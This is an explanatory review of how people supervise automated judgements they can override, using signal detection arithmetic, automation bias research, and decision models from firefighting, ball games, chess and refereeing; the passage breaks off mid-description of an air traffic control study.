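# How people supervise automated judgements they can override

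## What supervising an automated judgement involves

Supervising an automated judgement means deciding, case by case, whether to accept it. The judgement might come from a camera system that signals offside, a model that scores a mammogram for cancer, a formula that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending, or a coding agent (an AI program that writes and runs software) that asks permission to run its next command. In each case a person, the supervisor, sees the judgement and has the authority to override it (reject or change it). Psychologists and engineers have studied this arrangement for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. It has since spread to hospitals, courts and welfare offices, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems.

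A supervisor can correct a machine's mistakes, but can also override a correct judgement with a wrong one. When the machine is usually right, the supervisor has far more opportunities to introduce errors than to correct them.

### From the flag to the report

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a general framework for oversight with the example of a radiologist who reads head CT scans in an emergency department, looking for fresh bleeding inside the skull. An AI tool has already analysed each scan, highlighting suspect regions and giving a probability that the patient has a haemorrhage. Suppose it marks a small bright patch and gives a high probability.

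The radiologist first monitors the tool by checking its flag against the image for signs that the tool is wrong. Old calcium deposits, for example, look bright on a CT scan, as bleeds do. The radiologist then assesses the risk. Keeping a wrong flag may lead to treatment the patient doesn't need, while rejecting a correct one leaves a bleed untreated. Finally, the radiologist decides whether to override the flag and, if so, intervenes by changing the report the tool generated.

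Gaube and colleagues draw these steps as a loop because an intervention changes the situation and monitoring continues. Any step can fail on its own. The relevant cue may be missing from the screen, or the radiologist may overlook or misread it. Even after a sound decision, the radiologist may lack the permission, skill or time to carry it out. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as gathering cues until there are enough to justify stepping in, a process psychologists model as evidence accumulation.

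Other people oversee the same tool at a slower pace. A clinical safety officer watches for a gradual decline in its performance, a governance committee can restrict it to certain patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it. Only the radiologist can act before a given verdict reaches the patient. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces privacy rules within the EU's own institutions, regards that moment as potentially the most consequential, and its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concentrates on it.

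### Three aims of oversight

Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish three ways of achieving this, from easiest to hardest.

The easiest form of supervision is handover, in which the human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of what it can do. If the CT tool goes down, the radiologist reads the scans unaided. Even handover is less safe than it sounds. The EDPS warns that automated systems are often poor at detecting their own limits, and that a system may register high uncertainty but have no way to pass the case to a person.

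Error detection is harder because the system is running normally, and the supervisor has to notice that one of its outputs is inadequate and decide whether to override it. The hardest task is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, where the human overrides wrong outputs and leaves good ones alone so reliably that the pair can do better than either would alone. The supervisor's own mistakes count here too. A radiologist who catches every false flag but also deletes many true ones has detected errors, but may still have made the department's performance worse.

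### Four outcomes, two quantities

The automated judgement is right or wrong, and the supervisor accepts or overrides it, so there are four possible outcomes. When the judgement is wrong, overriding it results in a caught error and accepting it results in a missed error. When the judgement is right, accepting it is a correct acceptance, and replacing it with a wrong one is a false override. Researchers who study AI advice use other names for the two failures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance.

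Two rates summarise a supervisor's record. The hit rate is the share of wrong judgements that the supervisor overrides, and the false-override rate is the share of correct judgements that they override.

A supervisor can do badly because they can't tell wrong judgements from right ones, or because they can tell but still override too much or too little. Signal detection theory separates the two. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the theory to the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner's insight that sensations vary randomly from trial to trial. Someone who repeatedly compares a 20-gram weight with an 18-gram one will sometimes say the lighter one is heavier because it really felt heavier, not because they guessed.

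Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying the theory to people who check AI. Each automated judgement leaves the supervisor with some impression, faint or strong, that it is wrong. Wrong judgements leave stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap: some correct verdicts look fishy and some wrong ones look fine. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The threshold is how strong the impression has to be before the supervisor overrides. From the two rates anyone can calculate both:

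d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-override rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-override rate)]

Here c is the threshold, called the "criterion" in the theory, and z converts a percentage into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. When c is zero, the threshold lies midway between the two averages. A higher c means that the supervisor requires more evidence of error.

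An example in the encyclopedia shows why the separation matters. Two people take a memory test in which half the faces are old and half are new. The first recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones, while the second recognises 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of 2, so their memories are equally good, but most people would conclude from their overall scores of 84% and 74% that the first person's is better. The second person scores lower because they are readier to say yes.

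A test of supervisors should include correct judgements as well as errors, because a supervisor who overrides everything would get full marks on a test made only of errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about examinations in which candidates check an AI's draft, where scoring only the errors they catch rewards suspicion. It proposes including statements that are true but surprising alongside the planted errors, and marking candidates on whether they leave the true statements alone.

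All of this assumes that someone can tell which judgements were wrong. Later scans usually show whether a judgement about a bleed was correct, but Langer and colleagues note that anyone who wants to measure how well people detect unfair outputs must first choose a standard of fairness.

### A thousand judgements, fifty of them wrong

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 yes/no judgements and gets 50 wrong, so the base rate of error, p, is 5%. Suppose also that its supervisor has a d′ of 2, about the same as the people in the memory test.

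Suppose this supervisor overrides fairly readily, catching 60% of the errors and overriding 4% of the correct judgements. (As a check, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(4%) is −1.75, which are 2 apart.) They catch 30 of the 50 errors but also wrongly override 38 of the 950 correct judgements. With the 20 errors they miss, that leaves 58 wrong judgements, eight more than there would be without a supervisor.

A stricter threshold reduces the total number of mistakes. With the same d′, a supervisor who catches 48% of the errors and overrides 2% of the correct judgements leaves 26 missed errors and 19 false overrides, 45 in all. The lowest total this person can reach is about 40, with an even stricter threshold that catches about 32% of the errors and overrides about 0.7% of the correct judgements.

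| Supervisor (d′ = 2) | Caught errors | Missed errors | False overrides | Wrong verdicts left | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | – |
| Overrides readily (60%, 4%) | 30 | 20 | 38 | 58 | 93% |
| Stricter (48%, 2%) | 24 | 26 | 19 | 45 | 96% |
| Most accurate (32%, 0.7%) | 16 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 98% |

The rule behind these figures takes two lines to derive. Out of N judgements, the supervisor removes N × p × (hit rate) errors and adds N × (1 − p) × (false-override rate) new ones. The removals outnumber the additions only if

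hit rate ÷ false-override rate > (1 − p) ÷ p

When p is 5%, the right-hand side is 95 ÷ 5 = 19. The supervisor who overrides readily has a ratio of 60 ÷ 4 = 15, which is below 19, and so does harm. The stricter supervisor has a ratio of 48 ÷ 2 = 24, which is above 19, and so does some good.

A very strict supervisor, who rarely overrides, has a high ratio but catches almost no errors, so the highest ratio isn't the best target. The best threshold is the weakest impression of error that still justifies an override. Correct judgements are 19 times as common as wrong ones here, so overriding breaks even when the impression is exactly 19 times as likely to come from a wrong judgement as from a correct one. On any weaker impression, the supervisor should accept the judgement. For two normal curves of equal width, the best threshold is c = ln(19) ÷ d′, or about 1.47. The two less accurate supervisors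 in the table have thresholds of 0.75 and 1.05, so both override too readily. A colleague watching them wouldn't think so, because they accept more than nine verdicts in ten.

How much a supervisor can help depends heavily on how often the machine is wrong. If it is wrong 20% of the time, the same person, using the best threshold, can reduce 200 errors per 1,000 judgements to about 112. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the best they can do is reduce 10 errors to about 9.5. As the machine improves, a supervisor whose sensitivity stays the same can contribute less and has more opportunities to override correct judgements.

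If anything, these numbers overstate how well supervisors do, because they are for a yes/no judgement, where rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. When there are a dozen possible diagnoses, or endless ways to write a line of code, a supervisor can correctly reject the machine's answer and replace it with another wrong one. The calculation also assumes that the bell curves have equal width, which is often untrue of real data, and that the supervisor knows the base rate.

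Measuring d′ in a real job is harder still, because errors are rare. Someone who handles 100 judgements from this machine will see about five errors, and if they catch all five, the formula gives an infinite d′. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction, adding half a case to each count, and advise estimating sensitivity across several tasks.

### When some mistakes cost more

So far every wrong verdict has counted the same, but a radiologist would consider some worse than others. In Peh and colleagues' general formula for the best threshold, the break-even likelihood ratio is (1 − p) ÷ p, multiplied by what is at stake when the judgement is correct and divided by what is at stake when it is wrong.

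Suppose the 1,000 judgements are all-clears from the CT tool, 50 of them are wrong, and missing a bleed is ten times as bad as reporting one that isn't there. The break-even ratio falls from 19 to 1.9. The best supervisor with a d′ of 2 now catches about 75% of the errors and overrides about 9% of the correct all-clears, leaving 12 missed bleeds and 89 false alarms. That is twice as many wrong verdicts as the tool would produce alone, but it is still the right policy because it does less harm. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the total is about 210, compared with 500 with no supervisor and about 350 at the threshold that was best for accuracy.

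For positive flags, wrongly overriding the tool is the more harmful error because it means missing a bleed, so the radiologist should require strong evidence before overriding. The radiologist therefore needs two thresholds for the same tool, and a general instruction to "be more sceptical of the AI" would improve one and worsen the other.

The right threshold also depends on whether the person or the machine is the better judge. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) models a person who forms an opinion and then sees the machine's. (It counts accepting correct advice as the "hit", so its signs are the reverse of those above.) The person can end up right in three ways: both were right from the start, the person was right and rejected wrong advice, or the person was wrong and accepted correct advice. Someone who always accepts the machine's judgement has the machine's accuracy,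 and someone who never does keeps their own. If the person can't tell good advice from bad, any policy in between gives an accuracy in between, so changing the threshold can at best match the better of the two. Beating both requires sensitivity, which is why synergy is the hardest of the three aims.

One data set that Berger and colleagues analysed shows how much a bad threshold can reduce accuracy. The task was to spot fake hotel reviews. The machine was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%. People were not good at telling when the machine was wrong, but their larger problem was that they rejected its advice far too often, given that they were nearly guessing themselves. That problem was also easier to fix.

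### What an agreement rate leaves out

Organisations that want to know whether their supervisors are doing their job often have only the agreement rate, the share of automated judgements that the supervisor accepts. Researchers also use agreement to measure reliance. The rate falls by the same amount whether an override is good or bad, so it doesn't show how many overrides were good.

In the earlier example of a machine that makes 50 errors in 1,000 judgements, three supervisors could each accept 95% of the judgements and still leave different numbers of errors. The first overrides exactly the 50 wrong judgements and leaves no errors. The second overrides 50 at random, which on average corrects two or three errors and reverses 47 or 48 correct judgements, leaving about 95 errors. The third, in the worst case, overrides 50 correct judgements and leaves 100 errors.

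Accuracy is a better measure, but it counts missed errors and false overrides equally. The stricter supervisor in the table misses 26 errors and makes 19 false overrides, while a very reluctant one with the same d′ misses 44 errors and makes one false override. Both leave 45 wrong verdicts, but they are not interchangeable if a missed error is a missed bleed. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, argue that the usual evaluations of decision aids overlook this kind of difference. A display can change how much evidence people require, and therefore the mix of errors they make, without changing their accuracy.

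A high agreement rate may mean that nobody is really supervising. The European Data Protection Supervisor argues that a decision is in effect automated if people accept the output mainly because a machine produced it, even if a person signs the decision. But careful checking of a very good machine would produce an equally high rate. To tell which is happening, someone has to review a sample of cases, including accepted ones, and find out which judgements were wrong.

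### Automation bias, complacency and private information

Automation bias means giving an automated judgement more weight than its reliability warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, repeats the standard definition, which is using the machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias causes two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a bleed that the CT tool also missed. In a commission error, the person follows the machine's wrong advice, such as by reporting a haemorrhage because the tool marked a calcium deposit. Both are missed errors in the sense used above.

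Bias means relying on the machine more than its reliability warrants, so a supervisor can miss most of its errors without being biased. The most accurate supervisor in the table lets 34 of 50 errors through, but given what this person can see, overriding more often would make the results worse. Showing bias requires evidence that the supervisor relies on the machine more than is justified by the base rate of errors, the consequences of each kind of mistake, and the supervisor's ability to tell the machine's errors from its correct judgements.

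*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency as monitoring an automated system less often than one should, with worse performance as a result. It is more likely with highly reliable systems. Judging whether someone checks too rarely again requires a benchmark, because even a supervisor who checks at a sensible rate will occasionally miss something. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the older research, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays a central role. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and it affects experts as well as beginners.

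Private information is the best reason to expect a supervisor to add anything. It consists of relevant facts that the supervisor has and the machine lacks. A radiologist may know that the patient fell down the stairs an hour ago, or that an old scan shows the same bright patch. The EDPS mentions welfare claims in which the applicant's hardship appears in no document. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists among the hopes behind human oversight that people may judge single or unusual cases better than machines do, and private information is one reason they might. In signal detection terms, private information raises d′. A supervisor who has only the machine's inputs, and reads them less well than the machine does, will tend to disagree with it when it is right.

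### Four conditions for an effective supervisor

Sterz and colleagues draw on philosophy, law and psychology to identify four conditions a person must meet before their oversight can reduce risk.

The supervisor needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button can provide this power, as can the right to disregard a recommendation. A stop button that doesn't work is a "pseudo-option". Power can also be merely formal. The EDPS points out that people may hold back from overriding because they fear the consequences if the machine turns out to have been right.

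Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. Self-control means being able to choose a course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion and boredom both undermine self-control. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, the job itself has deprived the supervisor of self-control, and it would be unfair to blame them.

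The last condition is fitting intentions, which means the supervisor must want to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Less extreme cases are probably more common. A manager who has to fill a post with the strongest candidate and also guard against unfair scoring has two duties that can conflict. If every override requires a written report, a supervisor who would struggle to explain a doubt may let the verdict stand.

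On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and an effective supervisor is one who also has the right intentions. It follows that a supervisor who lacks the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent a harm is not morally responsible for it, even if they are officially named as responsible.

The conditions affect different parts of the arithmetic. Knowledge and attention mostly determine sensitivity, while intentions and the drawbacks of speaking up mostly move the threshold. Without causal power, neither sensitivity nor the threshold matters, because no override takes effect. The account deliberately leaves open how much of each condition is enough, since that varies with the setting. Where the aim is accuracy, the base rate helps determine this. When a machine is wrong one time in twenty, a supervisor knows enough to be useful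 if the share of its wrong judgements they override is more than 19 times the share of its correct ones they override.

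## How experts decide under pressure: models from firefighting, ball games and refereeing

Sensitivity and threshold describe a supervisor's record over many cases, but not how the supervisor reaches any one decision or how long it takes. Many supervisors have only seconds. Psychologists have studied quick decisions most closely among people who make them for a living, such as fire commanders, handball players and football referees. Hardly any of these people had a machine to overrule, so their methods apply only partly to supervision.

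### Recognition on the fire ground

Decision theory long taught that a careful chooser lists the options, scores each one on everything that matters and picks the one with the highest total. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 American fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, to find out whether people decide this way during a fire. Each officer described a difficult incident from start to finish. The interviewers then rebuilt the timeline and marked the points at which the officer could have acted differently, 156 in all.

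The officers made 78% of these decisions in less than a minute. At 127 of the 156 decision points, they recognised a familiar kind of situation and responded in the usual way. They compared options at fewer than 12% of the points. Most officers didn't feel they had decided anything, and the interviewers often had to suggest what else they might have done. Deliberation was common only during a week-long fire at an oil pumping station, which was unlike anything the local crews had seen.

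Klein and colleagues called their account the recognition-primed decision model. The commander matches the scene to a type of situation learned from past fires. Each type comes with goals, cues to watch, expectations about what will happen next, and a list of possible actions, starting with the most typical. The commander considers these actions one at a time, without comparing them, and imagines carrying out an action if there is any doubt about it. If the imagined action works, the commander orders it. If it nearly works, the commander adjusts it, and if it fails, the commander considers the next one.

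In one rescue, a commander went through the whole procedure in under a minute. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a road sign at a highway overpass. He first thought of the standard harness, which fastens from the front. He pictured turning her over and saw that it would endanger her and his crew, and he judged that fastening the harness from behind would strain her back. A standard rescue strap had the same drawback, and he couldn't think of another way to use it that was simple enough to explain to his crew. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which buckle easily from behind, and he ordered one. The belt was too big and the woman slipped through it, luckily into the arms of a second crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that he could have secured her with a plain rope. Recognition quickly supplies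 a workable action, but the procedure doesn't include a search for the best one.

Of the model's parts, expectations matter most for supervision, because a commander notices trouble when one of them fails. One officer led his crew into a burning house and aimed water at what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues attributed his decision to a mismatch, because the heat, noise and effect of the water didn't fit together as they normally do. A radiologist who feels that an AI tool's flag is wrong before being able to explain why may be reacting in the same way.

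The evidence comes from what people remembered, in some cases more than five years later. The interviewers did not formally check whether different coders would classify a decision the same way, and they studied how officers decided without assessing how well. However, they asked first about deliberate comparison and tried other descriptions only when an officer couldn't recall making one. That should have inflated the number of comparisons, but they still found few.

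A bigger problem for this report is that the fire study had a category for cases where the commander chose among options supplied by someone else, but found none. A supervisor is always in roughly that position, because the machine supplies a ready-made answer. The study therefore shows how experts form their own judgements, and perhaps how they sense that something is wrong, but it provides little evidence of how they decide when the first option they consider is someone else's.

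### Taking the first option

Handball players have even less time than fire commanders. In *Take The First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) proposed that they choose the first adequate option that comes to mind. This rule works if better options tend to come to mind earlier. Skilled players are expected to think first of the pass or shot that best fits the situation, with later ideas coming from looser associations. If so, thinking longer mostly adds worse options and gives players more chances to abandon a good one.

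The experiment put athletes in realistic game situations and recorded the options they named and the one they finally chose. According to Buszard (2013), 60% of the handball players kept their first option, and those who named one or two options made more correct decisions than those who named five or six. Strategies that produced fewer options also led to more consistent choices. *When to blink and when to think* reports a further experiment with 54 handball players, in which those who preferred intuition to deliberation chose faster and better. But experts were also the most intuitive, so it's hard to tell whether relying on intuition improved the players' decisions or was only safe because they were already skilled.

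Chess allows a clearer test because engines and grandmasters can grade every move. An earlier study of 34 players, some of them grandmasters, supported the rule. Move quality declined from the first idea to the second to the third, and time pressure didn't hurt the very best players. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the study with 92 weaker but still serious players. For each of four positions, players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to add other candidates, and four minutes to calculate and make a final choice.

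These players kept their first move only 37% of the time, and experts did not rate it significantly better than the second, third or fourth. Raab and colleagues conclude that the rule becomes reliable only at higher levels of skill. They also report that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, though the average expert rating rose from 2.32 for the quick move to 2.93 for the final one. The rise was larger in tactical positions, where a single concrete threat can decide the game. Contrary to the theory's prediction, stronger players named more candidate moves, not fewer.

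If an expert's first idea is usually their best, a display that shows the machine's verdict first may stop an expert supervisor from forming their own. The risk is smaller for a merely competent supervisor, whose first idea has no special value.

### When intuition deserves trust

Fire commanders have good intuitions, but many confident professionals don't. Klein spent much of his career studying successful experts, and Daniel Kahneman spent much of his documenting errors of judgement, so they expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). They agreed on two conditions that an environment must meet before anyone can develop skilled intuition in it.

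The environment must first contain regular cues to what is going on, even if nobody can put them into words. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't say how, but researchers took them through particular cases and identified the cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A stock trader has no such cues, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price.

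People must also have the chance to learn the cues, which takes practice and good feedback. Feedback can be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was often right about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

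Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and people who select staff. Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein think such patchy expertise is normal. An auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud, and the auditor's confidence may not indicate which task they do well. Confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is, and thin or repetitive information can be very consistent. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt certain that he could tell which candidates would make good officers. Results from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but his feeling of certainty persisted.

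Both conditions are probably not met often when a person supervises a machine, even if that person is an expert in the task. To override well, a person needs cues to the machine's errors, which are not the same as cues to the right answer. A radiologist knows that old calcium looks like blood on a scan. That knowledge helps if the AI tool mistakes calcium for blood, but the tool may also fail on images that no human would find difficult. A software update can also change which cases the tool gets wrong, so that what the radiologist has learned about it is out of date.

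Feedback is the scarcer of the two. A good machine makes few errors for its supervisor to learn from, and the supervisor learns from a missed error only if somebody reports it. Supervisors remember the errors they catch but may never hear about the rest, so they can grow more confident without becoming more skilled. Sometimes the decision itself hides whether it was right. A judge who rejects a low risk score and jails the defendant never finds out whether that person would have stayed out of trouble if released. If a doctor treats a patient because of a false alarm and the patient recovers, the treatment can look like a success.

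Sports officials are among the supervisors best placed to learn whether they were right, because replays can settle many of their calls within minutes. Programmers get quick feedback when a coding agent's command fails, but little or none when the agent introduces a flaw that causes no immediate error. Other supervisors could learn more if their employers told them how the verdicts they accepted turned out, as well as the ones they rejected.

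A formula based on an expert's judgements can be more accurate than the expert. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from their scores on a personality test. The researcher worked out statistically how each clinician weighted the scores, then applied those weights to new patients. The formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it was modelled on, because it treated identical cases identically. A supervisor who overrides a machine after looking at the same information is likely to introduce the same inconsistency.

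### What a referee decides, and in what order

Refereeing is closer to supervision than firefighting is, because a referee's job is to judge other people's actions, and many sports now use video systems in those judgements. Football referees also make decisions constantly, many of them decisions not to blow the whistle. *The Referee's Challenge* (Raab, Avugos and colleagues, 2021) cites a count from the 2000 European Championship, in which a top referee made three or four decisions per minute of actual play.

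Samuel, Tenenbaum and Galily (2021), in *An integrated conceptual framework of decision-making in soccer refereeing*, argued that each of these calls is the end of a sequence. Samuel, Filho and Galily (2024), in *Attention allocation in elite football refereeing*, list its steps:

1. where to run
2. where to look
3. what to anticipate
4. whether an offence has occurred
5. what to call
6. whether to keep or change the call
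7. how to carry it out

The referee goes through these steps in every attack. An early mistake limits the later steps. A referee who has run to the wrong place may have a defender's back in the way when the foul happens, and good judgement at step five can't make up for what they didn't see. With experience, running and signalling take almost no conscious effort. Samuel and colleagues expect stress to reverse this, so that the referee has to think about routine movements and has less attention left for the call. They expect lapses to cluster at the most anxious moments, such as just after a video review has overturned an important decision.

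Samuel, Tenenbaum and Galily supported the original framework with data from 20 elite referees and assistants. The data gave it face validity, meaning that it looked right to people who do the job, which is weak evidence. In *Developing and testing the Expanded Sport Official's Decision-Making Model*, Kostrna and Tenenbaum (2022) ran an experiment on a related model that adds emotion and anticipation. They showed video clips to 56 basketball officials wearing eye-tracking glasses. Some officials made their calls with crowd noise and colleagues judging them, and they were less accurate than those who worked without these stresses. Accuracy was lowest on clips that withheld part of the play, which forced officials to anticipate. College officials were more accurate than high-school officials and directed their gaze with more purpose, though the two groups must have differed in many ways besides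 experience.

The sequence shows where a machine's judgement comes in. A video assistant usually intervenes at step six, after the referee has run, looked and made a call. An AI tool that highlights suspect regions on a scan comes in at step two and influences where the radiologist looks. If it highlights the wrong place, or nothing, the radiologist may never gather the evidence that would justify an override.

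### From applying the rules to managing the game

Referees don't always aim for the accurate call. Under football's laws, a player who insults the referee should be sent off. In a survey of 113 referees that Raab, Avugos and colleagues discuss, about 74% would have shown a red card for an insult about sexual orientation, but about 33% for one about the referee's appearance, and roughly one in eight would have ignored the insult about appearance. In another study, referees left rule violations unpunished at 96% of 618 penalty kicks. Officials call this game management. They overlook trivial offences so that play can flow, or clamp down early so that a bad-tempered match doesn't turn violent.

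Earlier theories treated a referee's choice as a trade-off between accurate calls and adequate ones, or between a quick intuitive reaction and a slower check on it. Raab and colleagues objected that neither account predicts when a referee will switch between them. They propose that each referee has a personal threshold of aggression, below which the referee applies the rules and above which the referee manages the game. A "law enforcer" has a high threshold and a "game manager" a low one. This threshold is a level of aggression on the pitch, not the amount of evidence a supervisor needs before overriding.

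In a calm match, both referees therefore apply the rules and make similar calls. When aggression rises and falls, as it does in most matches, the game manager switches sooner. In a match that is rough throughout, under the model, both decide mainly by staying consistent with their own early decisions. Raab and colleagues speculate that this happened when Germany played Cameroon at the 2002 World Cup, where the referee showed a yellow card in the eighth minute and 13 more later.

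The model's mechanics come from decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend introduced in 1993. Suppose a referee is choosing between a foul with a yellow card and a foul without one. The referee's attention moves between considerations, such as the late contact, the player's earlier warning and a similar offence the other side got away with. Each consideration raises or lowers the referee's preference for each option. These preferences add up over time, and the first to reach a set level, θ, determines the call. A higher θ makes deliberation longer and usually more accurate, but a referee in a hurry has to accept a lower one.

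Raab and colleagues suggest setting each referee's θ from a questionnaire on preference for intuition, with the formula θ = (36 − score) ÷ 36. A score of 0 gives a θ of 1, and a score of 18 gives 0.5. θ would then move up or down as the match changes, in steps of perhaps 0.1. These numbers are proposals that were not derived from referees' behaviour, and Raab and colleagues call empirical validation of the model "a future goal". They outline an experiment in which both types of referee would judge video clips from calm, fluctuating and consistently rough matches.

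That experiment will have to resolve two ambiguities in the model. The paper uses θ both for the point at which deliberation stops and for the point at which a referee starts managing the game, and there is no obvious reason why the two should have the same value. Managing the game can also mean calling fewer fouls or more, so almost any change in a referee's behaviour would fit the model unless it specifies the direction beforehand.

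The distinction between accurate and adequate calls matters when counting overrides. A referee who waves play on after a trivial foul hasn't necessarily misjudged it. If a machine had correctly flagged that foul, an accuracy score would count the referee's decision as a false override, even if the referee also saw the foul and disagreed only about whether to stop play.

### Adding up noisy evidence

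Decision field theory is one of a family of evidence accumulation models, which predict both what people choose and how long they take. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) describes these models in detail. The diffusion decision model, the simplest version for a choice between two responses, can be applied to a supervisor.

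The supervisor keeps a running total that starts at zero. Signs that the machine's judgement is wrong push the total up, and signs that it is right push it down. Over time the total tends to move in the correct direction at an average speed v, called the drift, but it also jumps about at random, and s measures the size of these jumps. When the total reaches +a the supervisor overrides, and when it reaches −a the supervisor accepts. If the drift is constant, the chance of a correct decision and the average time it takes are:

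accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Times are in arbitrary units and exclude viewing the screen and pressing a button.

When v and s are both 1 and the boundaries are at ±1 (a = 1), the supervisor is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units on average. Halving a to 0.5 reduces accuracy to 73% and average time to 0.23 units. The supervisor takes about 70% less time but makes more than twice as many mistakes, because a short run of misleading evidence is now enough to trigger a response. Strickland and colleagues note that telling people to hurry tends to lower their boundaries in experiments.

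Drift depends on how clear the evidence is and how well the person can read it, so expertise can raise it. Someone with a drift of 2 and boundaries at ±0.5 is right 88% of the time, and takes a quarter of the time that the slower person needed for the same accuracy. Fire commanders who recognise a situation at a glance may be in this position, as may grandmasters who play well against the clock. Divided attention lowers drift. In simulated air traffic control, people who also had to watch for certain call signs gathered evidence about the main task more slowly or less cleanly.

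### A head start for the machine

So far the supervisor has begun with an open mind. Someone who sees the machine's verdict first, and knows that it is usually right, may begin closer to accepting it. In the diffusion model this is a shift in the starting point. If the verdict is wrong and the total starts at a distance h below zero, on the side of acceptance, then as long as h is smaller than a:

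chance of overriding = (1 − exp(−2v(a − h)/s²)) ÷ (1 − exp(−4av/s²))

The numbers below are made up for illustration. Both v and s stay at 1, and the machine has a head start of 0.5.

| | Boundaries at ±1 | Boundaries at ±0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides a wrong verdict, no head start | 88% | 77% |
| Overrides a wrong verdict, head start of 0.5 | 64% | 20% |
| Overrides a correct verdict, no head start | 12% | 23% |
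| Overrides a correct verdict, head start of 0.5 | 3% | 2% |

Narrower boundaries reduce the chance of overriding a wrong verdict by 11 percentage points for the open-minded supervisor and by 44 for the one who leans towards the machine. With boundaries at ±0.6, the second supervisor starts 0.1 away from accepting and 1.1 away from overriding, so a little noise in the machine's favour is enough to make them accept. Greater skill helps only partly, since doubling the drift raises the chance of an override from 20% to 33%.

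Leaning towards the machine can still be sensible. Without the head start, the supervisor would wrongly override 12% of correct verdicts even at the slower pace, and most verdicts are correct. For these values of v and s, the ideal head start is half the natural logarithm of the odds that the machine is right. This gives 0.5 for a machine that is right about 73% of the time, and 1.47 for one that is right 95% of the time. The second value is beyond a boundary at 1, so a supervisor who is content to be 88% sure has no reason to examine that machine's verdicts. Checking is worthwhile only for a supervisor who wants more certainty than the machine's record already provides and is prepared to take the time.

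If the machine again gets 50 of 1,000 judgements wrong, a supervisor with a head start of 0.5 and boundaries at ±1 leaves about 48 wrong verdicts. With boundaries at ±0.6, the same person catches only 10 errors, wrongly overrides 21 correct judgements and leaves about 61 wrong verdicts. In signal detection terms, hurry has lowered d′ from about 2.2 to 1.2, making the supervisor worse at telling errors from correct judgements. It has also raised the threshold c from about 0.7 to 1.4, making the supervisor more reluctant to override the machine.

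### What people do with an automated aid

Researchers have fitted accumulation models to the decisions of people using automated advice, and the advice seems to act differently from a head start. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021) had 24 people judge whether pairs of aircraft would come too close. Each person made 2,400 decisions, some alone and some with an aid that was right 90% of the time.

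In their model, "conflict" and "no conflict" each have their own running total, and the first to reach its boundary determines the response. If the aid warns of a conflict, the warning could speed up the total for "conflict", which the researchers call excitation. The person then treats the warning as evidence in its own right, like the aircraft's speed and position. Or the warning could slow down the total for "no conflict", which they call inhibition. This leaves more of the decision to the person, who still has to find evidence of a conflict on the screen but is slower to conclude that there isn't one.

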